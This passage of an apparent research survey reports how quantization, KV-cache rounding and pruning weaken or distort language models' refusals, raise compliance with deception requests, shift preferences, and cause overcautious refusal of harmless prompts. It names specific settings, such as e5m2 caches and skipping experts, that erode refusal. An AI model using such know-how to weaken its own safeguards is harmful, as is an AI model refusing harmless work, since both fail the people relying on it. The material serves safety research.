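| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | 26% | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | 53% | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | 6% or less | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | 6% or less | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

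The 2.79-bit Qwen stopped rebutting the stereotype mainly because it stopped writing anything new. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing, and often endorsed the stereotype. Bonsai still refused 98.8 percent of plainly harmful requests, so a refusal test would have missed the change. Bonsai is weaker evidence about rounding than the other three, because its makers also retrained it.

The measured increase in Gemma's endorsements depends heavily on the judge. Claude, the main judge, measured a rise of 16.9 points, but Gemini, a second judge, measured only 5.0. Both measured a large rise for Bonsai. Before Ferrara added a rule for replies that open by repeating the prompt, Claude had labeled 134 replies as endorsements when the model had only copied the stereotype from the prompt.

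The 3-bit copies in the BBQ study probably used about 3.5 bits per weight, counting their scales and offsets. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Their results may also differ because the BBQ study used much smaller models.

### Requests to deceive, and moral questions

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested deception and moral judgment in Qwen3-4B. They compared the BF16 original with an 8-bit copy, an AWQ copy and a copy made by simple 4-bit rounding, using samples of 300 for most tests. All figures are percentages:

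| Test | BF16 | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 |
| Complied with unsafe requests | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 |
| Followed ordinary instructions | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Moral judgment (ETHICS) | 68.22 | 70.00 | 65.00 | 62.87 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.64 | 71.93 | 70.47 | 67.25 |

The 11-point rise in deception is the most worrying result. If the two sets of 300 replies were independent samples, the 95 percent interval would run from about 3 to 19 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this was the largest change among a dozen comparisons in the same tests. The 8-bit copy also changed by 4.3 points. The test measures whether a model goes along with a user's request to deceive, and some of its prompts are deliberately ambiguous. It doesn't show that the 4-bit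 copy would deceive its user without being asked.

The 5.35-point drop in moral judgment is poor evidence that the model's moral views changed, because the same copy also lost 4.39 points on general knowledge and 5.00 on a science test. A model that has become a little worse at hard questions will also get more moral questions wrong.

Incoherent replies probably explain part of an apparent loss of safety in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. At 4 bits, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.67 to 77.56 percent, but the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. Agnihotri and colleagues identified these replies by counting repeated three-word sequences. When asked for an insult, the quantized model repeated that it was "not insinuating" anyone.

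The multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to write a coherent sentence, barely showed this. At 4 bits, the 1.7B model's ETHICS score fell by only 4.3 points, while the share of programming problems it solved fell from 41 to 9 percent.

The 4B model seems to have stayed coherent, since it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, although its success rate on real users' prompts, which are often vague, fell by 8.3 points. Its rise in deception is therefore more likely than the smaller model's rise in compliance to be a real shift, but a direct count of incoherent replies would strengthen the case.

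### When a changed answer suggests a changed value

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, predicts models' choices better as the models get larger. If a model scores two outcomes at 5.0 and 4.9, a tiny error from quantization can reverse their order, but the model had almost no preference between them. If instead every outcome that involved honesty fell by a full point relative to the rest, the model's values would have changed.

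As with refusals, the net shift helps tell these cases apart. If 20 answers change on questions that set honesty against kindness, and 18 of them change toward kindness, noise is an unlikely cause, because random flips would be that lopsided only about once in 2,500 tests.

Even a shift mostly in one direction can occur simply because the quantized model answers "unknown" or chooses the first option more often. The shift is stronger evidence of a changed value if it appears under different wordings, is larger than the shift in an 8-bit copy, and remains after incoherent replies are excluded. The evidence is stronger still if the shift also appears on questions that the original model answered confidently. The deception shift is larger than the 8-bit shift, but nobody has done the other checks on it.

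### Preferences, politics and agents

A model trained on text written by another model can pick up that model's preferences even if the text never states them. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) used this effect to give models a preference for pandas, then asked for their favorite animal in 50 ways and recorded the probability of "panda". Two 4-bit quantization methods, HQQ and NF4, changed the same layers by the same amount overall, but the preference grew to about 1.3 times its original strength under HQQ and shrank to about 0.3 times under NF4.

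Control models without the trained preference went through the same quantization, so this wasn't just a general change in how the models talk about animals. Kaya found that the specific pattern of rounding errors, as well as their size, affects refusal, and this result extends that finding to a preference. But a recently trained liking for pandas may be much more fragile than a value that shaped a model's whole training.

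Political opinions seem more stable. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit form. They varied the language, the wording and the order of the options, and averaged over 300 combinations. Quantization had the smallest effect of anything they varied. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

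They also measured how often each model's top answers were extreme and how often they leaned in a given direction. Both rates changed by at most 5 percentage points between precisions. Individual answers could have changed in ways that canceled out in these totals, but the result is good evidence against a large systematic shift in these models' stated politics. The 4-bit format was NF4, which had greatly weakened the preference for pandas.

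There is much less evidence about which goals quantized agents pursue over many steps. *SteerDistill* (2026) reports that quantized agents overlook task requirements or conditions in their environment, and *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* found that such failures can multiply while an agent's final score stays the same. Both papers measure how well an agent carries out a task, and an agent that overlooks a requirement hasn't necessarily adopted a different goal. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), quantized and full-precision Qwen3 models inferred their opponents' strategies in much the same way, but this result concerns the models' beliefs about a game rather than their goals in it.

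No published study appears to have tested whether quantization changes a model's wider system of preferences or its persistence with a goal, though suitable tests exist. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) told agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to pursue something else. Recent models mostly kept to the goal, but they often abandoned it after reading a record of a weaker agent that had drifted. Researchers could run the same simulation many times with an original model and its 4-bit copy and compare how often each abandons the goal.

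## Why refusal can fail while fluency survives

Several of the copies in the refusal tests refused less often but still wrote well. A common explanation is that fluent writing draws on a model's whole internal state while refusal depends on a small part of it, so an error that is small on average can be large in the part that matters for refusal.

### The refusal direction and the first few tokens

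The numbers that each layer passes on for a token, often several thousand of them, make up the model's internal state, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a model's refusals depend largely on how far this point lies along one direction. Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction by averaging the state $h$ over harmful requests and subtracting its average over harmless ones:

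$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless})$

Removing this direction from a model can eliminate most of its refusals. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version altered in this way. The original gave harmful answers to 5 percent of 313 forbidden requests, and the altered version to 90 percent.

In 2025, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's reply, a pattern known as shallow alignment. This would explain why forcing the first words of a reply weakens refusal, and why changing a single early token can turn a refusal into compliance.

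Depending on a single direction doesn't by itself make refusal fragile. Suppose the internal state has 4,000 numbers with a typical size of 1, and rounding adds a random error of about 0.1 to each. Measured by the sum of squares, the error is 1 percent as large as the state (40 against 4,000), which may be too little to affect fluency. The error along any single direction is also about 0.1. If the signal along the refusal direction has a size of 1, this error will rarely matter. If the signal is only 0.1, the error is as large as the signal. Xu and colleagues express this as

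$\text{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \text{SNR}_{\text{whole}}$

where SNR is the squared size of the signal divided by that of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the squared signal per dimension in the refusal directions, relative to the average for the whole state. In the example $\alpha$ is 0.01, so the ratio drops from 100 for the whole state to 1 for refusal.

The argument therefore works only if the refusal signal is weak as well as confined to a few directions. Xu and colleagues say that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the state as a whole. But they derive this figure by assuming that $\alpha$ lies between 0.001 and 0.01, because such values would explain their results. Rounding errors could also do more damage than random noise if they lined up with the refusal direction.

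### Rounding the KV cache

Xu and colleagues tested the idea by rounding the KV cache and leaving the weights at 16 bits. The keys in the cache determine how much attention the model gives each earlier token, and the values hold the information it then takes from those tokens. Each key or value is a list of numbers, which the software rounds to $b$ bits on an evenly spaced grid, as it would a group of weights. The step is

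$s = \dfrac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$

A channel is one position in the list. A few outlier channels usually set the step for all the others, as outlier weights do. If two outliers stretch a key's range from −7 to 8, the step at 4 bits is 1. A channel whose values always lie between −0.4 and 0.4 then becomes 0 for every token, and whatever it encoded is lost. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.06, and the same channel keeps around 14 distinct values.

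The main measure in the study is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

$\text{refusals lost} = \dfrac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits but answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}$

Xu and colleagues applied it to eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. These are some of the results on 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Cache bits | Perplexity, relative to original | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, rounded | Refusals lost |
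|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 1.10× | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03× | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 1.26× | 91.9% | 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8× | 93.1% | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 9.1× | 93.8% | 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900× | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% |

Xu and colleagues present Mistral as their leading example of a loss that perplexity doesn't detect, but its overall refusal rate fell by only about one percentage point. Going by the percentages, it complied with 50 of the 328 requests it had previously refused and refused 44 it had previously answered, so 18 percent of its responses switched between refusal and compliance. A measure that counts only lost refusals leaves out the 44 new ones, so it can't show either the small net change or the total number of switches.

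Yi-1.5-9B is a better example. Its refusal rate fell 17 points while its perplexity rose 26 percent. In most other cases where refusal dropped sharply, fluency failed too. For example, the 4-bit cache raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.5 to about 45,000, which any quality check would catch. Refusal is not always more fragile than fluency, since Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often even though its perplexity nearly quintupled.

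A standard setting in vLLM produced a large net loss of refusals. The engine can store the cache in 8-bit floating-point formats, and Xu and colleagues tried two of them with Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful requests. With the e5m2 format, the model's refusals fell from 99 to 69, a loss of 30.3 percent. With e4m3, it lost 7. In the larger test, the same model had lost only 0.2 percent of its refusals with an evenly spaced 8-bit grid. Caches that use 8 bits can differ greatly in how finely they store the numbers that matter. The e5m2 format uses most of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes, so its only values from 1 to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.

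### Three types of failure

To find where the damage occurs, Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone cost 69 percent of the refusals in a smaller test set. In Gemma-2-9B, no single layer cost more than about 5 percent. They then took each model's most sensitive layer and compared one scale shared by the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel. The share of lost refusals that separate scales prevented was

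$\text{PCR} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}$

They use this number, called per-channel reduction, to sort models into three types of failure. In *outlier-crushes-safety*, the information needed for refusal is in ordinary channels, and a quantization step sized for the outliers erases it. Giving each channel its own scale should fix this, and in Gemma-2-9B it prevented every lost refusal in the layer tested.

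In *outlier-as-safety*, the information is in the outlier channels themselves. Separate scales don't help much because they leave the quantization step in those channels almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues also measured the rounding error along the refusal direction and found it 8.2 times stronger in a model with a low PCR than in one with a high PCR. This measurement is more direct evidence for the geometric account than the assumed value of $\alpha$.

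In *multi-layer dilution*, the damage is spread across many layers, so repairing one or two is not enough. Yi-1.5-9B has 48 layers, and rounding any one of 33 of them alone eliminated more than 10 percent of the refusals.

The types are less distinct than their names suggest. None of the eleven models clearly fit the outlier-as-safety type, because separate scales prevented at least half of the refusal losses in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving smaller groups of channels their own scales made the losses 46 percent worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to multi-layer dilution, but only 3 of that model's 32 layers had passed the 10 percent mark.

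The position of the damage within a reply fits shallow alignment in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose replies all departed from the original model's at the first token. Mistral's replies departed anywhere from the first token to the thirty-first.

### Refusing the wrong requests

At 2 bits, the models stopped refusing between half and nearly all of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and they began refusing harmless ones. Xu and colleagues used XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound alarming. Yi-1.5-9B originally refused 2.0 percent of the safe requests and 76.5 percent of the unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, it refused 85.2 percent of the safe requests and complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe ones it had previously refused. Even if it also began refusing every unsafe request it had previously answered, it would refuse only 58 percent of the unsafe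 requests, a smaller share than of the safe ones.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that had only become more permissive would refuse fewer requests of both kinds, not more of the harmless ones. However, every model's perplexity at 2 bits was at least about ten times the original's, so some of the replies were probably garbled. Two people who checked a sample of the automatic labels counted garbled text as refusal and still confirmed the losses, which suggests that much of the compliance with harmful requests was real. By the same rule, many of the new "refusals" of harmless requests could be garbled text.

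### Inside the copies that refuse less

Rounding doesn't seem to damage refusal by disturbing a single direction. Kadadekar compared the refusal directions of 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies with those of their originals and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya cites a similar result from Chhabra and Khalili, who found similarities above 0.99 in 8-bit and AWQ copies.

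Kadadekar also found that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, as the geometric account would suggest. But this pattern held across the copies in general and did not distinguish those that refused less. Changes in the models' uncertainty about the first token, which could matter if alignment is shallow, did not distinguish them either. With so few copies, these tests could have missed a moderate difference.

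A nearly unchanged refusal direction doesn't rule out the geometric account, because a request could still move the copy's state a different distance along that direction. The cosine only compares the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in each model, so it wouldn't detect this change.

Kaya measured this distance in the state just before each reply began. A lower value should mean more compliance, and a higher value less:

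| Model and test | Altered copy | Movement along the refusal direction | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Standard 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Double the rounding error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | Standard 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Standard 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
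| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Double the rounding error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | Standard 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

Movement along this direction has some connection with refusal but predicts it poorly. The two standard copies whose behavior shifted had both moved the expected way, but so had copies that behaved normally. Qwen2.5's largest movement under a standard 4-bit copy came in the test where its compliance didn't rise, and Llama's largest drop in compliance came with movement the wrong way. Across all the altered versions of Llama in the free start, the correlation was −0.54, which was barely statistically significant. For Qwen2.5 in the forced start it was −0.44, which was not significant.

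One possible reason is that recognizing danger and refusing are separate steps. Prosvirnin and colleagues tried to measure recognition alone. Just before a model began its reply, they identified the words each layer was closest to producing and counted those related to safety, such as words for risk or illegality. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more of these words than a harmless request that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means the word counts don't distinguish the two kinds of request, and most unmodified models scored about 0.97.

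Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the score by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, while those of the larger ordinary models moved by less than 0.01. Qwen3-1.7B's share of harmful answers did not rise, going from 20.4 to 18.8 percent. In three 4-bit Qwen3 models, words related to compliance also became more common on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. None of the three gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16, although Prosvirnin and colleagues call growing compliance with dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models. The internal change may be an early sign of a weakness that stronger attacks would expose, or it may have no effect on behavior.

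The geometric account explains why perplexity is an unreliable check on refusal, and why the location of an error can matter more than its average size. It can't yet predict which copy will refuse less. Even within the cache study, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B had similar PCR, at 55 and 50 percent, but with a 4-bit cache Qwen lost 90 percent of its refusals and Yi lost 5 percent. Kaya's experiments on rounding errors suggest that a single direction might not be enough to predict this, because an error's effect adds up over all the weights and a measurement at one layer and one position captures only part of it. If a model's goals depended on similarly weak signals, perplexity wouldn't show damage to them either, but none of these studies tested for such signals.

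### Repairs and what they cost

For the KV cache, the simplest repair is to spend a little more memory where the damage occurs. Depending on a model's PCR and how many layers are sensitive, Xu and colleagues either keep certain layers at 16 bits or give every 64 channels their own scale. Four of their results show the range:

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | After | Extra cache memory |
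|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Scale for every 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Scale for every 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |

The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no training. The repair depends heavily on which layers are protected. When Xu and colleagues protected the two layers of Qwen2.5-7B that an attention-based method selected, the model still lost 88.9 percent of its refusals. The repair was least effective for Mistral, where most of the apparent damage was churn.

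Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, apply the same idea to individual weights. They score each weight $\theta$ by

$\text{score}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta \, I_{\text{general}}(\theta)$

where $I$ measures how strongly the model's errors on a set of texts respond to a change in that weight, and $\beta$ sets how much to discount weights that matter for everything. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. They report that this reduces the loss of both safety and fairness without retraining. The cost is size, because every tenth of the weights kept at 16 bits adds 1.2 bits to the average. Their safety score also relies on harmful requests in English, although they found the worst losses of safety in other languages.

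Another approach changes what the rounding method tries to preserve. Wee and colleagues adjust the model before rounding so as to minimize

$L = \text{KL}(p_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, p_Q) - w \cdot \text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_Q)$

Here $p_Q$, $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the next-token distributions of the quantized model, the safety-trained original, and the model before safety training. The second term pushes $p_Q$ away from $p_{\text{base}}$, but only on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$. When Wee and colleagues applied this term to the whole vocabulary with $w = 1$, perplexity rose to about 69,000, because the quantized model could lower $L$ by moving ever further from $p_{\text{base}}$.

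With both the weights and the intermediate results at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5 on a safety benchmark without the second term and 60.1 with it, so the term recovered about half of the loss from the full-precision score of 62.6. In Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best competing method was only 0.3 points, out of 2.9 lost. The Llama result probably overstates the benefit, since Wee and colleagues report the best of five values of $w$, and the other four scored between 58.1 and 59.0. The benchmark mainly tests knowledge about safety, not refusal, though they also report that their copy of Qwen2-7B resisted harmful requests better than competing ones. The method slightly raises perplexity and needs the model from before safety training, which developers don't always release.

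Developers can also patch a copy after rounding it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, use the original model to build a set of training examples, then train the quantized copy to prefer safe replies, updating only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores the original model's level of safety while largely preserving usefulness. Wee and colleagues object that the patch needs extra data and loses some of the efficiency of quantization because it mixes precisions and covers only the weights.

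Some of the damage that Chen and colleagues set out to repair comes from causes other than rounding. They report that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests and its 4-bit AWQ copy with 42.4 percent. But they tested the copy with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal, and under those settings the original complied with 29.8 percent. AQLM, which trains the model during quantization, produced a compliance rate of 18.5 percent with ten harmless training examples and 77.4 percent with ten harmful ones. Most of that difference is due to what the model learned from the examples.

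*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair damage from earlier training. Tan and colleagues started with chat models that had lost refusals during further training, in most cases because the data included harmful examples. While rounding to 8 bits, they adjusted the scales and clipping limits so that harmful requests produced internal states further from those of harmless ones. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3 to 7.6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than a point. This supports the geometric account more directly than a correlation does, because they changed the internal states deliberately and behavior changed with them. The quantized model also behaves quite differently from its source model. That is welcome when the source model is unsafe, but someone trying to preserve a model's goals would need to know which of its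 behaviors to restore and which to leave alone.

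## What removing parts of a model does to its behavior

Rounding moves almost every weight by a small amount. Pruning sets some weights to zero and, in its simplest form, leaves the rest exactly as they were. Removing a weight $w_i$ is the same as giving it an error of $-w_i$, so the earlier estimate of how errors shift a behavior becomes

$\Delta \approx -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{removed}} g_i w_i$

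where $g_i$ is again the rate at which the behavior changes as weight $i$ increases. This is rough, because the estimate assumes small changes and pruning can remove half of a model's weights. But it shows why the choice of weights matters. Removing weights with a positive $g_i w_i$ makes the behavior less common, and removing weights with a negative one makes it more common.

### Choosing what to remove

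Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also take the size of the inputs into account, as AWQ does. Their method, Wanda, runs a calibration text through the model and scores each weight by

$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the size of that input over the whole text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

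Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs times their weights, and one weight has to go. The calibration text has two tokens:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Inputs at the two tokens | 6 and 8 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Size of the input | 10 | 1 |
| Wanda score | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Output without this weight | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.2 and 1.6 |

With both weights in place, the output is 1.5 at the first token and 2.0 at the second. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller (0.2 versus 0.5), which reduces the output by 80 percent. Wanda removes the second weight instead, which reduces the output by only 20 percent.

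Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in LLaMA-7B. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 46.9 percent with magnitude pruning and to 54.2 percent with Wanda. In LLaMA-65B, Wanda lowered the average by only 0.3 points. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones, did about as well as Wanda.

Chips gain little speed from zeros scattered through a table of weights. Some methods therefore zero two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern Nvidia's chips can process faster. This restriction lowered the score of LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda to 48.5 percent.

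Structured pruning removes whole units, so the tables themselves shrink. A unit can be a neuron, along with all the weights leading into and out of it. In a mixture-of-experts model it can be an expert, one of many small networks within a layer. A part called the router picks a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs, giving each a weight. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score expert $j$ by its average contribution to the tokens it handles:

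$S_j = \text{mean}\big(r_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2\big)$

where $r_j(x)$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $x$ and $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output. The average leaves out tokens that went to other experts, so an expert that is rarely used but important can still score highly. After removing half of the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, Lasby and colleagues measured a loss of at most 2 percent on code generation.

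Merging two experts into one average expert also saves memory, but it did worse on tasks that require writing. The router mixes the two originals in different proportions for different tokens, and a single average can't reproduce that.

Depth pruning removes whole layers. A common rule scores each layer by how much it changes the model's internal state:

$\text{influence} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{in}}, h_{\text{out}})$

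If a layer's output has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its input, the layer scores 0.02 and is among the first to be removed. None of these scores measures a layer's effect on refusal. A layer that barely changes its input overall may still make a change that refusal depends on.

### Losing whole layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, applied this rule to four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed two of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original models refused 66 to 97 percent of 100 unsafe prompts, while the pruned copies refused 29 to 51 percent. Math and tool-use scores fell even more, to at most 7 percent of the originals'.

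When the pruned Llama stopped refusing, some of its replies may have been nonsense rather than compliance. When it was asked for JSON, a common data format, it produced output that a program could read only 10 percent of the time. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. This search agreed with human labels on 92 percent of a sample of 240 replies, so it recognized refusals reasonably well, but they did not check whether the other replies were harmful.

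The copies also became worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The gap between the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt shrank to 29–64 percent of its original size. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 46 percentage points to about 17.

### What retraining puts back

Developers usually follow depth pruning with a short round of training, sometimes called healing. Dhoka and colleagues prepared six sets of examples, covering JSON output, tool use, instruction following, math, safety and general requests. The original model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the successful ones for skills that a program could check. They then trained the pruned copy on a million tokens from these sets.

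For Qwen2.5, the mixture of examples had a large effect on refusal:

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, then trained on equal shares of all six sets | about 99% | 59% |
| Pruned, then trained on a mixture with no safety examples | 50% | 6% |

The first retrained copy was as overcautious as the original, while the second failed to refuse half of the unsafe prompts. Yet both copies scored within 4 percent of the original on an average of correct refusals and correct answers, so someone who looked only at that score would think both had recovered.

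More training could bring a copy closer to the original on some tasks and move it further away on others. Training on about 4.5 million tokens instead of one million raised the SmolLM2 copy's math score from 15 to 34 percent of the original's, but lowered its tool-use score from 93 to 77 percent. One retrained copy of Llama had learned something new, since it produced valid JSON twice as often as the original.

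This is why a copy that has been through retraining is a newly trained model and not only a smaller one. Let $W$ be a table of original weights, and let $M$ be a table with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight removed. Then

$W_{\text{pruned}} = M \odot W, \qquad W_{\text{retrained}} = M \odot W + \Delta W$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. Every number left in a copy pruned by magnitude or Wanda comes from the original. The change $\Delta W$ comes from the new examples, and it also depends on how long the training lasts and which layers the developer allows to change. The examples show what the original did on certain prompts, but not what it would have done elsewhere. If a goal made no difference to any of those answers, the training would have no way to restore it. Nobody has tested this with goals, but the results for refusal show how much can depend on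 what a developer thinks to include.

### Pruning that raises refusal

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed weights from Mistral-7B to make it safer. They gathered harmful and safe replies from the model, used a version of the Wanda score to measure how much each weight mattered for each group, and looked for weights that mattered much more for the harmful ones. They removed about 3 percent of the model's weights in stages, without retraining. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 55.7 to 93.2 percent, and the share of harmful replies fell from 22.8 to 1.2 percent.

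The pruned model was also much more cautious. It refused 46.0 percent of harmless requests, up from 22.7 percent, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. On HarmBench, refusals rose by 37.5 points but harmful replies fell by only 21.6, so about 16 points of the increase came from requests that the original model had already answered in a way the classifier labeled safe. In two larger Mistral models, refusals of harmless requests rose by only about 8 points.

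Depth pruning lowered refusal in all four models tested, while Si and colleagues' method raised it. The two studies used different models and removed different amounts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. But the rules do differ in a way that the formula suggests should matter, since the layer score doesn't measure how a layer affects refusal, whereas Si and colleagues chose weights for their connection to harmful replies. How they removed the weights also mattered. Removing 3 percent evenly across the model in a single pass left 11.2 percent of replies harmful and cut the usefulness score to 2.70.

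### How few weights can matter

Much smaller removals can also have large effects. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying it by how fast the model's prediction of a harmful reply changes as the weight changes, much like $g_i w_i$ above. They kept weights that were important for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect.

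Weights identified using examples of one kind of harmful content, such as malware, also affected the production of other kinds, such as hate speech. These weights were most clearly separate from those behind ordinary abilities in models that had been through safety training. The pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain its dangers. Refusal depended on a largely different set of weights, and damaging either refusal or the ability to produce harmful content left the other mostly intact. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at producing harmful content.

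The effect of pruning those few weights does not show that the behavior is stored in them. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. Training the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored the behavior, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived. Pruning could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities, and the same may be true of goals.

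One of their experiments tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Removing a small set of weights before this training reduced this spread, while the model still learned to give the bad advice. A tendency that appears across many situations is more like a goal than a single refusal is, and this one depended partly on those weights. But the researchers had searched for them, and removing random weights did not have this effect.

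Safety behavior can be just as vulnerable to targeted removal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1 to 5 percent of a model's neurons, chosen for their role in safety, badly weakened its safe behavior with little effect on general ability. The paper proposes removing such neurons gradually and retraining the model so that safe behavior depends on more of the network.

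### Using fewer experts

Operators can also skip experts without deleting them. In vLLM and llama.cpp, this takes one line of configuration. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, reduced the number of experts per token by a quarter to a third, then sent the models harmful requests inside a jailbreak prompt that told them not to refuse:

| Model | Experts used per token | Harmful replies, original | Change (points) |
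|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

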